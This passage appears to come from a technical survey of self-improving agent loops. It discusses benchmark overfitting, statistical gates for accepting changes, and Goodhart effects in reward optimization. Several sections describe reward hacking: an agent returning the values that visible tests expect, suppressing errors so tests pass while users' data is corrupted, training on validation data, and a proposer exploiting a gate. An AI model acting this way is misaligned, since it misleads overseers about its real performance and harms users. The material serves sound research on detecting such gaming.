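| Meta Harness | 16/24 | 14/20 | 30/44 | 26/44 |
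| RELAI-VCL | 19/24 | 13/20 | 32/44 | 34/44 |

GEPA raised the pass rate on the first 12 tasks from 62.5% to 70.8%, but its agent scored 54.5% on all 22, below the unmodified agent's 56.8%. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi conclude that GEPA overfitted. The scores alone are weak evidence for this because the differences are so small. GEPA's agent passed two more attempts out of 24 on the first 12 tasks, three fewer out of 20 on the 10 new tasks, and one fewer out of 44 overall.

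GEPA's prompt is more convincing. It grew from 5 lines to 103, and the additions included three lessons about particular tasks from the first set. One lesson named a web-server task and gave the file path where its checker would probably look for a page. Advice like that can raise the score on one task but is unlikely to help with cryptography or protein design.

RELAI-VCL rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already solve, and the researchers credit this rule for its results. But they work for the company that makes RELAI-VCL, and the method could also edit more parts of the agent than the other two could. Meta Harness, which edits the harness code and has no such rule, did slightly better on the new tasks. The study ran only one search per method, so it can't establish which feature mattered.

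A gain on reused tasks may also come just from more attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a revised version of Terminal-Bench with three models. A harness-improving loop ran for five rounds, and the unchanged harness made five independent attempts at each task. The unchanged harness solved 82.0% of tasks in at least one attempt, while the loop's five successive harnesses together solved 79.0%. On a single attempt, the harness the loop selected solved 69.7% and the original solved 67.6%.

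They then divided the 89 tasks into 45 for improving the harness, 10 for selecting a version and 34 for the final test. The selected harness scored 1.2 points higher than the original with Claude Opus 4.6, the same with GPT-5.4 and 1.4 points lower with GPT-5.4 mini. Both harnesses averaged 63.2%.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the loop had learned shortcuts for its training tasks. Another possible explanation is that ten selection tasks were too few to detect small improvements. Each task is worth 10 points, so the loop could easily have overlooked a harness that was truly 5 points better. The test was also noisy. If the old and new harnesses got different results on 20% of attempts, the average difference would have a standard error of about 3 points. The experiment makes a large general gain unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

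The same study found clear benefits in long video games. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent must discover, letting Claude Opus 4.8 revise its full harness during play raised its score from 43.3 to 77.5. Each revised harness only had to work in the game where the agent developed it, so it was meant to fit that game closely.

### Why heavily used benchmarks often hold up

Machine-learning researchers have reused some test sets for years and tried thousands of models on them. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) summarises two studies from 2019 that found less inflation of results than this reuse might suggest. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images, by following the original procedures. Models scored noticeably lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets largely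 carried over. Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants see a public score throughout and get a final score on separate data.

One proposed reason is that models tend to make the same mistakes, so testing a thousand similar models gives far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a lucky score. Bertran and colleagues investigate another possible reason, that successful methods can be described in a few words. If the final model takes only a short description from the test set, that description can't contain much detail about individual examples.

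This idea has a precise form. Let M be the number of different final versions that a procedure could produce, depending on the results it sees. For any such version, with probability at least 1 − δ, the score P on n examples and the population value P̄ satisfy

|P − P̄| ≤ √(ln(2M/δ) / (2n)).

With 200 tasks and 95% confidence, the formula allows an error of 14 points if the proposer writes 100 candidates before seeing any results, since M is then 100. If each of 100 yes-or-no results can change what the proposer writes next, M can be as large as 2¹⁰⁰ and the formula allows 43 points. The voting trick with random answer sheets used one yes-or-no result per sheet and produced an error of about 21 points.

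### Compressing what a research agent learned

To test the idea, Bertran and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Opus repeatedly edit a program that trains a model, using a validation score as its guide. Each time the score reached a new best, a second agent summarised the method in at most 32 tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A third agent then tried to reproduce the result from only this summary and the training data, without access to the validation data or the first agent's code or log.

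The experiment covered eight datasets, including images, text and census records. The third agent reproduced 38 of the 41 new best results to within 5%. In one language-model experiment, the first agent made about 30 non-default choices. A 16-token summary was enough to match its performance, but performance dropped sharply when the summary was cut to 8 tokens.

The 5% margin makes the count of 38 look stronger than it is. In a separate check, agents with a blank summary averaged 91.1% on a dataset of positive and negative sentences. A search there ended at 94.3%, so a blank summary would have counted as a successful reproduction. A reproduction is stronger evidence on datasets where the search made a large difference, such as synthetic gene data, where a blank summary gave 61.8% and a search reached 74.9%.

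In another experiment, the first agent learned only whether each submission had beaten the previous best. On all eight datasets, it did at least as well as an agent that saw full scores. The search allowed at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, so about 14 million sequences of answers could lead to the seventh improvement. With 5,000 validation examples, the formula allows an error of up to 4.7 points at that stage. The actual gap between validation and held-out scores was at most 1.9 points on the five classification datasets.

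The researchers also tried to make the method fail. They let agents read the validation examples, told them to maximise the score at all costs and, for several datasets, used smaller validation sets. The agents began training on the validation data, and 38 of 102 results were more than 10% better on validation than on held-out data. None of those 38 could be reproduced from a 128-token summary, but neither could 6 of the other 64. Because this overfitting was extreme, the experiment doesn't show how well the summary check would detect milder cases.

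### Where each finding should hold

The number of examples explains much of the disagreement. Most of the validation sets in the compression experiments had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, while the Terminal-Bench studies had dozens of tasks at most. If two versions get different results on 20% of examples, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.6 points with 5,000 examples, 3.2 points with 200 examples and 13 points with 12 examples.

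The formal guarantees also weaken with fewer examples. For 50 submissions and seven improvements, the error they allow grows from 4.7 points with 5,000 examples to more than 23 with 200. A short description isn't reassuring by itself either, because 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 530 bits, enough to encode the answers to all 200 yes-or-no questions. Agents don't normally write such codes, but a 103-line prompt has plenty of room for hints about 12 tasks.

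What the proposer can see matters too. In the ordinary compression experiments, agents saw only scores and changed general choices such as model type or training schedule, so they had little opportunity to store details of individual examples.

A reused benchmark is more trustworthy when there are still large improvements to find. Hu and Tang ran a loop with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the question-sorting task. Starting from a one-sentence instruction, the loop made real gains of 37 to 39 points with every size of selection set, nearly all of them in the first round. They then restarted it from an instruction that already worked well. With 16 selection examples, the benchmark was too noisy to guide these later improvements, and the loop reported a gain of 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 2.2. With 256, it reported a gain of 5.4 points, and the real gain was 4.3.

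## Statistical tests for keeping a change

A statistical gate replaces the incumbent only if chance alone would rarely produce a score gain as large as the candidate's. Ordinary tests assume that the test data played no part in shaping the candidate, which isn't true in a loop that reuses its tasks.

### Two methods from 2015

In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published a method called the reusable holdout. An analyst works freely on a training set but can query a separate holdout set only through a program, which computes each answer on both sets. If the two answers are close, the program returns the training answer, which the analyst could have computed anyway. If they are far apart, the analyst has overfitted, and the program returns the holdout answer plus a little random noise. Each of these corrections uses up part of a fixed budget.

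Suppose a new version of the coding agent passes 66% of its development tasks, and the program tolerates a difference of 4 points between the development and holdout scores. If the version passes 64% of the holdout tasks, the program shows the owner 66%. If it passes 55%, the program shows roughly 55% and reduces the budget. A holdout set can therefore check a very large number of results, as long as few of them are overfitted.

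Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder, also in 2015, for competition leaderboards. The public score changes only when a submission beats the previous best by more than a set step. With a step of 2 points and a best score of 60%, an entrant who scores 61% still sees 60%, and one who scores 62.5% sees 62% because the Ladder also rounds. Submitting small random variations therefore mostly reveals nothing new. In steps of 2 points, the public score can rise at most 50 times. This limits how many different sequences of replies the Ladder can give, and so how closely submissions can fit the hidden data.

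Both methods keep reported scores accurate. The owner of a loop also needs a rule with a known risk of error for accepting changes.

### Four gates and the errors they limit

Recent gates differ mainly in which error they limit. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) limits the chance of a mistake in each decision. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate, SGM, that limits the chance of making even one mistake in a whole run. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) sets the same goal for its gate, REUSE, but lets the loop use one evaluation set throughout. Gao and colleagues' gate, TRUST, tolerates some mistakes and limits the share of accepted changes that do serious harm.

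In the table, a useless candidate is one that is no better than the incumbent, including one that is worse.

| Gate | What it limits | Limit in the experiments | What it requires of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | Chance of accepting any given useless candidate | 5% | The test tasks didn't shape the candidate |
| SGM | Chance of accepting any useless candidate in the run | 5% | Every test draws a valid new sample |
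| TRUST | Expected share of accepted changes that lose 10 points or more | 30% | Reuse inflates scores by no more than a set amount |
| REUSE | Chance of accepting any useless candidate in the run | 5% | The proposer learns only the gate's decisions from the evaluation set |

A limit of 5% per decision is much weaker than a limit of 5% per run, because the risk adds up over many candidates.

### Betting on a candidate

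PACE runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same tasks and ignores every task that both pass or both fail. A candidate that is no better than the incumbent should win at most half of the remaining tasks. PACE starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half of its current wealth on the candidate in each of these tasks, so a win multiplies its wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. It accepts the candidate as soon as its wealth reaches 20. Eight straight wins are enough, because 1.5⁸ is about 25.6, but a single loss raises the requirement to ten wins.

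If the candidate is useless, the bets are fair at best, so the expected wealth never exceeds 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. This bound covers the whole sequence of bets, so the gate can check the wealth after every task and stop at any point. An ordinary test loses its guarantee if someone keeps checking the result and stops as soon as it is favorable.

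ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that solved school mathematics problems. The loop used 40 development problems, and another 120 served only to check its decisions. The starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model by about 57 points. Over five runs, the greedy gate accepted an average of 3.4 changes per run, and 42% of the accepted changes brought no gain on the 120 separate problems. PACE accepted one change per run, always the real improvement, and both gates finished with the same gain.

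In a second test, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied at random. The greedy gate accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, depending on the model, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run and left accuracy almost unchanged.

A gain of 57 points is easy to detect. With a milder harmful instruction, the greedy gate gained 18 points and PACE gained 14. PACE's fixed stake makes small gains especially hard to accept. A gate that always stakes half its wealth grows that wealth in the long run only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the tasks on which the two versions differ. If they differ on 20% of tasks, the candidate must truly be 5.2 points better, and PACE would have at most a 28% chance of accepting one that is truly 3 points better, however many tasks it used. With this stake, the larger development set that ZayxShawn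 recommends when real gains are small would add little. A smaller stake would help, and so would spreading the wealth over several stakes, as SGM does in some of its tests.

### One error budget for the whole run

SGM divides a total error budget of 5% among all the tests that the loop will ever run. Test number k gets

0.05 / (k(k + 1)),

which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. These shares add up to no more than 5% even if the loop never ends, so the chance of any false promotion is at most 5%.

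The proposer can use development data in any way, but the gate must fix the candidate before drawing the test tasks. The gate can draw these tasks at random from a fixed pool, even if some recur in later tests, but the result then applies only to that pool. A candidate that had memorised the pool would be better on it, so accepting that candidate would be correct by the test's standard.

Wu and colleagues demonstrated the gate on an image classifier, with 25,000 random draws per test. The first candidate, which continued training with a lower learning rate, scored 11.9 points higher in the test, and the gate accepted it. The next candidate scored 0.43 points higher than the incumbent on development data but 0.02 points lower in the test, so the gate rejected it.

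This protection also makes the tests miss more real improvements. In one calculation with at most 512 observations, a test at the 5% level detected a modest real gain 29% of the time, compared with less than 5% of the time at the level SGM sets for its tenth test.

The errors that SGM prevents may also be mild. In four simulated settings, a gate that tested every candidate at the 5% level made at least one false promotion in 3.35% to 3.95% of runs, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% for SGM. But nearly all of the difference came from changes that had no effect, and SGM finished with lower performance in every setting.

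### Testing every possible history

SGM's guarantee doesn't cover a loop that reuses one evaluation set and lets earlier results on that set influence later candidates. REUSE covers that case by combining a paired test, a restriction on feedback and a stricter error budget.

The paired test in REUSE starts from the same counts as PACE. Let n₊ be the number of tasks that only the candidate passes, n₋ the number that only the incumbent passes, and M their sum. REUSE calculates the chance that a fair coin tossed M times would come up heads at least n₊ times. If n₊ is 60 and M is 100, that chance is 2.8%. The gate accepts the candidate only if the chance is below a limit that depends on the round and the number of earlier promotions.

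REUSE shows the proposer only which candidate it promoted, if any. The proposer can study the development data in full but never sees scores or individual results from the evaluation set.

Because feedback is restricted, we can count everything the proposer could have learned from the evaluation set. Suppose the gate rejects all the candidates in the first two rounds and promotes the fifth candidate in round 3. Once we fix that history, the development data and the proposer's random choices determine the candidates for round 4. Nothing else from the evaluation set can affect them, so testing them on that set is as valid as testing them on fresh data.

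Nobody knows in advance which history will occur, so REUSE reserves part of its error budget for every possible one. If the proposer writes K candidates per round and p promotions have occurred before round t, the number of possible histories is

C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ,

where C(t − 1, p) counts the ways to choose the rounds with promotions, and Kᵖ counts the ways to choose the winning candidates. With eight candidates per round and three promotions before round 100, there are about 80 million histories. Each leads to eight new comparisons, so every comparison gets the error budget

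δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹],

where α is the total error budget. The first two factors divide the budget among rounds and numbers of promotions, and the others divide it among histories and candidates. Added up over everything that could happen, the budgets come to no more than α. With α at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every promotion in the run is a real improvement.

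REUSE splits each δ equally between the paired test and a lower bound on the size of the gain. The sum of these bounds is a certified minimum for total progress, but it can be very low. In ten runs that gained 6.38 points on average, the certified total was only 0.74 points.

### The smallest gain that the gate can detect

As the budget for each comparison shrinks, the gate needs larger gains. Sun and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the smallest gain it can detect:

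√(2d × ln(2/δ) / n),

where n is the number of evaluation tasks and d is the share of tasks on which the candidate and the incumbent get different results. The table applies it to 2,000 tasks, eight candidates per round, a total error budget of 5% and different results on 5% of tasks, or 100 tasks.

| Round | Earlier promotions | Wins needed out of 100 | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
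| 1 | 0 | 67 | 1.9 points |
| 10 | 1 | 77 | 2.9 points |
| 100 | 0 | 76 | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 3 | 89 | 4.3 points |

The formula is accurate only for very large evaluation sets. In round 1, a candidate that is truly 1.9 points better would pass only about two-thirds of the time.

Promotions raise the smallest detectable gain far more than failed rounds do, because each promotion multiplies the number of possible histories. Ninety-nine rounds without a promotion raise it from 1.9 to 2.8 points, and three promotions during those rounds raise it to 4.3. No candidate could gain more than 5 points here, because the two versions being compared differ on only 5% of tasks.

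A better gate design may not avoid this growth in the threshold. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of gates, the threshold must rise at about this rate to stop a proposer that deliberately exploits the gate's decisions. In their proof, the proposer attaches a random, useless feature to each small real improvement. A promotion is evidence that the feature happens to fit the evaluation set. After enough promotions, the proposer combines the lucky features into one candidate that scores much higher without any real gain. The proof uses graded scores, so it doesn't settle whether the same holds for pass-or-fail tasks.

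### When an evaluation set is spent

This calculation suggests a stopping rule, which is an inference that Sun and colleagues do not test. Once the smallest gain the evaluation set can detect exceeds any gain a new candidate could plausibly bring, further rounds can't produce a justified promotion, so the loop should either stop or get new tasks.

For the coding agent, this would happen quickly. Suppose it has 200 evaluation tasks and a typical candidate gets a different result from the incumbent on 40 of them. In round 1, REUSE would require 31 wins out of 40, an apparent gain of 11 points. By round 30, after three promotions, even 40 wins out of 40 wouldn't be enough.

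A patience rule stops a loop because recent candidates have failed, whereas the proposed rule would stop it when the evaluation set could no longer show that a candidate had succeeded, even though better versions may still exist. The owner can work out when that point is reached from the number of tasks, rounds and promotions and a rough idea of how often versions differ. It is harder to judge how large a gain is plausible, and the sizes of recent improvements on development tasks are only a rough guide.

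Switching to new tasks does not reset the error budget. If the loop allows a 5% chance of a false promotion on one set of tasks and another 5% on a second, the chance of a false promotion across both sets can reach 10%. An owner who expects to need two sets could allot 2.5% to each. Wu and colleagues note that restarting the budget in SGM does not preserve the original guarantee.

They also prove that if a gate divides a fixed budget among separate tests, and there is a fixed limit on how strong the evidence from any one test can be, the expected number of changes it accepts over an endless run is finite. A loop could avoid this outcome by collecting more evidence for each later test, which would take increasing resources.

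### Two hundred rounds on forest data

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset of forest land records. The task was to predict whether a patch of land had a particular type of tree cover. In each of 200 rounds, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct proposed up to eight changes to the classifier's training settings. The researchers ran each gate 30 times with evaluation sets of 2,000 and 10,000 examples, and used another 50,000 examples to measure real gains.

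The "best of eight" gate in the table promoted the candidate with the largest positive gain. The "5% per candidate" gate used an ordinary paired test as a simplified version of PACE. The "5% per run" gate divided its 5% evenly among all 1,600 possible candidates and did not correct for reuse. The figures are for 2,000 evaluation examples.

| Gate | False promotions | All promotions | Final gain |
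|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight | 75 | 390 | 7.04 points |
| 5% per candidate | 4 | 193 | 6.45 points |
| 5% per run | 0 | 38 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 0 | 97 | 7.02 points |

REUSE made no false promotions. With 10,000 examples, it gained 7.19 points, the same as the best-of-eight gate, which made 71 false promotions.

The result is weaker evidence about heavy reuse than one might expect from 200 rounds. REUSE screened candidates on 20,000 development examples before consulting the evaluation set, ten times as many examples as in the smaller evaluation set. In a later set of ten runs, it used the evaluation set only 4.3 times per run on average. Because of the screening, it also tested one candidate at a time, which made its error budget last much longer. On the fourth test, after two promotions, the smallest detectable gain would be about 2.3 points if the versions differed on 5% of examples.

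A version that used the evaluation set in every round also made no false promotions, but it averaged only 1.0 promotion per run with 2,000 examples and 3.3 with 10,000. REUSE therefore performed well partly because most of its search used other data.

Another experiment checked whether the statistical test made a difference. The researchers used 10,000 evaluation examples, cut the development set to 500 and loosened the screening so that more bad candidates passed. Over ten runs, REUSE rejected all nine useless candidates and made 47 promotions, none of them false. When the researchers removed the test and promoted every candidate that passed the screening, six promotions were false. The final gains were similar with and without the test.

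False promotions did little damage on this task. The worst one under the best-of-eight gate with 2,000 examples lowered accuracy by 0.89 points, which later improvements could easily make up for. Choosing REUSE over best of eight would have barely helped an owner who cares only about the final score, but it would have helped a lot if the owner needed to trust every entry in the log.

### Limiting the share of harmful changes

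TRUST accepts a candidate when there is strong enough evidence that it is not 10 or more points worse than the incumbent. This rule is meant to accept more improvements, but by design it can also accept a candidate that is slightly worse.

For each validation example, TRUST subtracts the incumbent's score from the candidate's to get a difference D between −1 and 1, then converts it to Y = (1 + D)/2. A candidate that is 10 points worse has an average Y of 0.45. The evidence starts at 1, and each example multiplies it by

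1 + η(Y − u)/u,

where u is 0.45 plus a correction for reuse, and η is the size of the bet, which the gate chooses before it sees the result. If η is 0.5 and there is no correction, a win multiplies the evidence by 1.61, a tie by 1.06 and a loss by 0.5. Even ties count slightly in the candidate's favour, because a candidate that was 10 points worse would lose more often.

Statisticians call this running product an e-value. If the candidate is at least 10 points worse, the e-value's expected value is at most 1, whether the gate uses all 40 examples in the round or stops early based on the results so far. The chance that such a candidate ever reaches an evidence level of 100 is therefore at most 1%.

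TRUST starts with an error budget of 30% for the run. By default, it allocates one percentage point to each of 30 rounds, so the evidence for the first acceptance must reach 100. After three acceptances, the default threshold falls to 25. A language model can raise or lower each candidate's allocation after reading about the proposed change and earlier rounds, but only before validation starts.

The requirement falls because TRUST limits a share. Suppose the gate has accepted R changes and tests a seriously harmful candidate with an error level of a. The candidate passes with a probability of at most a. If it does pass, it makes up at most 1/(R + 1) of all accepted changes, so it adds at most

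a / (R + 1)

to the expected harmful share. TRUST subtracts exactly this amount from its budget before each test. Since the total it subtracts never exceeds 30%, the limit holds whenever the run ends. An owner can stop after a long series of rejections or a large gain without weakening the guarantee.

Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with other gates on HotpotQA, DROP (questions that require counting or arithmetic with facts from a text) and APPS (programming problems). They ran every gate five times for 30 rounds in each setting. The table gives the final gains, in points, on separate test examples. They tested two versions of SGM, and the table shows the one that gained more.

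| Benchmark and model | Greedy | PACE | SGM | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.9 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 11.6 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 20.7 | 26.4 | 5.8 | 27.7 |
| DROP, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.2 | 29.7 | 0.0 | 31.5 |
| DROP, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 15.2 | 13.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| APPS, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.9 | 28.7 | 0.0 | 34.6 |
| APPS, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 28.0 | 26.2 | 10.8 | 26.5 |
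| Average | 23.6 | 22.4 | 2.8 | 24.8 |

On average, 45.59% of the changes that the greedy gate accepted did not improve results on the test examples, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. The theorem doesn't guarantee the 2.78% figure, because it limits only the share of changes that lose 10 points or more, and only to 30%. PACE did slightly better than TRUST on this measure, at 1.11%, but TRUST had a larger final gain in all six settings.

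The greedy gate still finished ahead of TRUST in two settings, by 4.8 points on DROP with DeepSeek and by 1.5 points on APPS with Qwen. In the DROP setting, it accepted 60% of the real improvements, while TRUST accepted only 12%. A permissive gate can do well when many proposals are good, because the improvements it accepts outweigh the mistakes. With only five runs per setting, however, neither lead is conclusive, nor is TRUST's average advantage of 1.2 points.

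One version of SGM accepted no changes in any run, and the other accepted three in 30 runs. SGM's strict goal partly explains why it accepted so few, but the choice of test probably matters too. With 40 examples and an error level of 2.5%, the simplest test in Wu and colleagues' paper requires an apparent gain of 43 points. Their betting test can accept smaller gains from the same number of examples, so the comparison doesn't show that a limit on errors across the whole run must always be this restrictive.

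### Assumptions that a loop can break

PACE's theorem assumes the candidate is fixed before the test, but PACE's loop reuses its development set. If the proposer has learned which problems are in that set, a useless candidate may win on more than half of the problems where results differ, and the 5% limit no longer applies. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the evidence about this kind of adaptation is empirical.

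TRUST corrects for the reuse of examples, but the owner has to guess how large the effect of reuse is. With the correction used in the main experiment, the theorem assumes that a candidate that is truly 10 points worse will still look at least 8 points worse on reused examples. A harness that stores validation answers could easily break this assumption. Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right correction from the data. When they removed the correction in one setting, the share of accepted changes that brought no improvement rose from 10% to 23%.

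REUSE doesn't require such a guess, but its evaluation set must not have influenced the starting agent, the development data or the proposer. An owner who reads the evaluation failures and then edits the proposer's instructions breaks this condition. A public benchmark might also break it if its tasks were in the training data of the proposer's language model.

The tasks must also be independent draws from the population the owner cares about. If the coding agent's 200 bug reports came from only ten repositories, one change suited to a single repository could win 20 tasks at once. A test that counted these as 20 independent wins would overstate the evidence.

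The experiments cover mathematics prompts for small models, classifier settings, question answering, short programming problems and simulations. None tests a coding agent that rewrites its own code over hundreds of rounds, where candidates can differ in many more ways and each evaluation takes far more compute.

Even when every assumption holds, these gates certify improvements only in the grader's pass rate P̄, not in the true objective J. Wu and colleagues say that an error budget cannot repair a misspecified objective. A stricter test can even favour an exploit. Suppose a change makes the coding agent return the values that visible tests expect, and the agent passes an extra 100 of 2,000 tasks without failing any that the incumbent passed. All 100 differing results are wins, so REUSE would accept the change even in round 100 after three promotions. A real improvement with 80 wins and 20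 losses would fail at that point.

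## How pressure on a proxy first helps and then harms

With unlimited evaluation tasks, the coding agent's gate would measure the population pass rate P̄ exactly and make no false promotions, but the agent could still get worse for users. A gate that picks the highest pass rate tends to select candidates whose pass rate overstates what they do for users, and this overstatement is likely to grow as the loop tries more candidates.

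In an invented example, each candidate has a 1% chance of being an exploit that raises P̄ by 20 points and lowers J, the true objective, by 10. Every other candidate is an ordinary edit that changes P̄ and J equally, by an amount that averages zero across edits with a standard deviation of 2 points. The loop measures P̄ without error and keeps the candidate with the highest P̄.

| Candidates tried | Chance of at least one exploit | Average change in P̄ | Average change in J |
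|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| 8 | 8% | +4.2 | +1.9 |
| 32 | 28% | +8.5 | +0.3 |
| 100 | 63% | +14.5 | −4.5 |

With up to about eight candidates, a wider search mostly finds better ordinary edits. Beyond that, it mainly makes finding an exploit more likely, and an exploit almost always beats the ordinary edits.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution. Long tails, meaning rare but very large errors like the exploit above, favour the strong form.

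### Four ways for a proxy to fail

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and *Embedded Agency* (2019) both summarise. All four can occur in the coding agent's loop.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus some unrelated error. Some of the agent's tests might check the exact wording of error messages, so a version that happens to word them as the test authors did would gain passes that no user would notice. If true gains and errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expected true gain is

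proxy gain × V / (V + W),

where V is the variance of true gains among the candidates and W is the variance of the errors. With equal variances, a candidate that looks 6 points better is really 3 points better on average. The owner gets less than the score promises, but a higher score still means a better agent on average, so this variant alone can't explain a decline.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves beyond the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. An agent that adds a few checks for likely errors to its patches may pass more tests and also serve users better. If the loop keeps optimising for passed tests, the agent may end up suppressing every error. The tests then pass because nothing crashes, while users' programs keep running on corrupted data. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change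 in behaviour can be sharp and come with little warning.

Causal Goodhart arises when a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. Versions of the agent that write many of their own tests may also write good patches, because both result from reading the repository carefully. If the grader rewarded the number of tests, the proposer could raise the score by telling the agent to write more, without making it read any more carefully.

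In adversarial Goodhart, the agent deliberately manipulates the proxy. It works out how the grader scores its output and exploits this, for example by finding the expected values and returning them. A more capable agent will probably find more such opportunities, so the proxy may become less reliable even if nobody changes the grader.

### Measuring the rise and fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first systematic measurement of this effect in language models. The researchers studied reward models, which learn from pairs of answers to predict which one a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judges, and its score counted as the true reward. The researchers used its labels on pairs of answers to train smaller proxy models,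 with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

They then optimised a GPT-3 model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. Best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the model's weights so that its answers score higher.

To measure how far each method had moved from the starting policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

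KL = average of log[π(y) / π₀(y)] over answers y drawn from π,

where π₀(y) is the probability that the starting policy gives to answer y, and π(y) is the probability after optimisation. Logarithms here are natural. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed and grows as π favours answers that π₀ rarely gave. With d = √KL, the true reward followed two curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

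R(d) is the average true reward minus its starting value, in standard deviations of the larger model's scores. The positive constants a and b come from fitting to data, separately for each method and proxy. In the best-of-n formula, a is the initial gain per unit of distance and b is the rate at which that gain shrinks.

Each peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at

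d = a / (2b), with a reward of a² / (4b).

The reward is back to its starting value at d = a/b, twice the distance to the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, which gives a peak at

d = e^(a/b − 1), with a reward of b × e^(a/b − 1).

The gain disappears at d = e^(a/b), about 2.7 times as far out as the peak.

With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n reward peaks at 1 when d = 2, and the gain is gone at d = 4. Gao, Schulman and Hilton convert these distances into numbers of samples using KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

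| Samples (n) | d | True reward gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

With best-of-n sampling, ten samples provide 83% of the possible gain, and it would take 24 million to lose all of it. The decline is slow because d, the square root of the KL divergence, grows only with the square root of log n. In reinforcement learning without a penalty on divergence, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Training for a few times as long can therefore take a run past its peak.

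Using the same a and b in the reinforcement-learning formula would give a peak at d ≈ 20. Each method has its own constants, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning is better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across methods.

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and the curve then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters had less to gain than one with 1.2 billion, but peaked at almost the same divergence. Penalising KL during training did no better than stopping early, though the researchers suspect that this result depends on their settings.

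They attribute the b term mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy moves away from the answers the proxy was trained on and the proxy has to score unfamiliar ones. They don't expect their curves to cover adversarial Goodhart, because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they advise caution about extrapolating to models that can. The larger reward model was a stand-in for people, so the curves also leave out any difference between what raters choose and what they want.

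### Whether the curves hold for newer models

Later work supports the general shape more than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgements in place of true reward. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well, so the results show a peak but don't settle which formula describes it.

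In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used more recent models to study how the height of the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Their true reward came from a 70-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.3, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

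The peak grew slowly, in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. A 500-fold increase in M, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%. The formula explained 95–99% of the variation in the peaks across model sizes, levels of label noise and two ways of optimising. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted just as well, but M and √M fitted far worse in every setting.

A theorem in the paper suggests why more optimisation can't make up for too little data. In a simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most

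σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible answers, K is the KL divergence allowed, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the data limit the gain and further optimisation can't raise the ceiling. The paper therefore recommends letting K grow in proportion to log(pM). This gives the owner a growth rate but no usable number, since p is a theoretical quantity that can't simply be read off a dataset.

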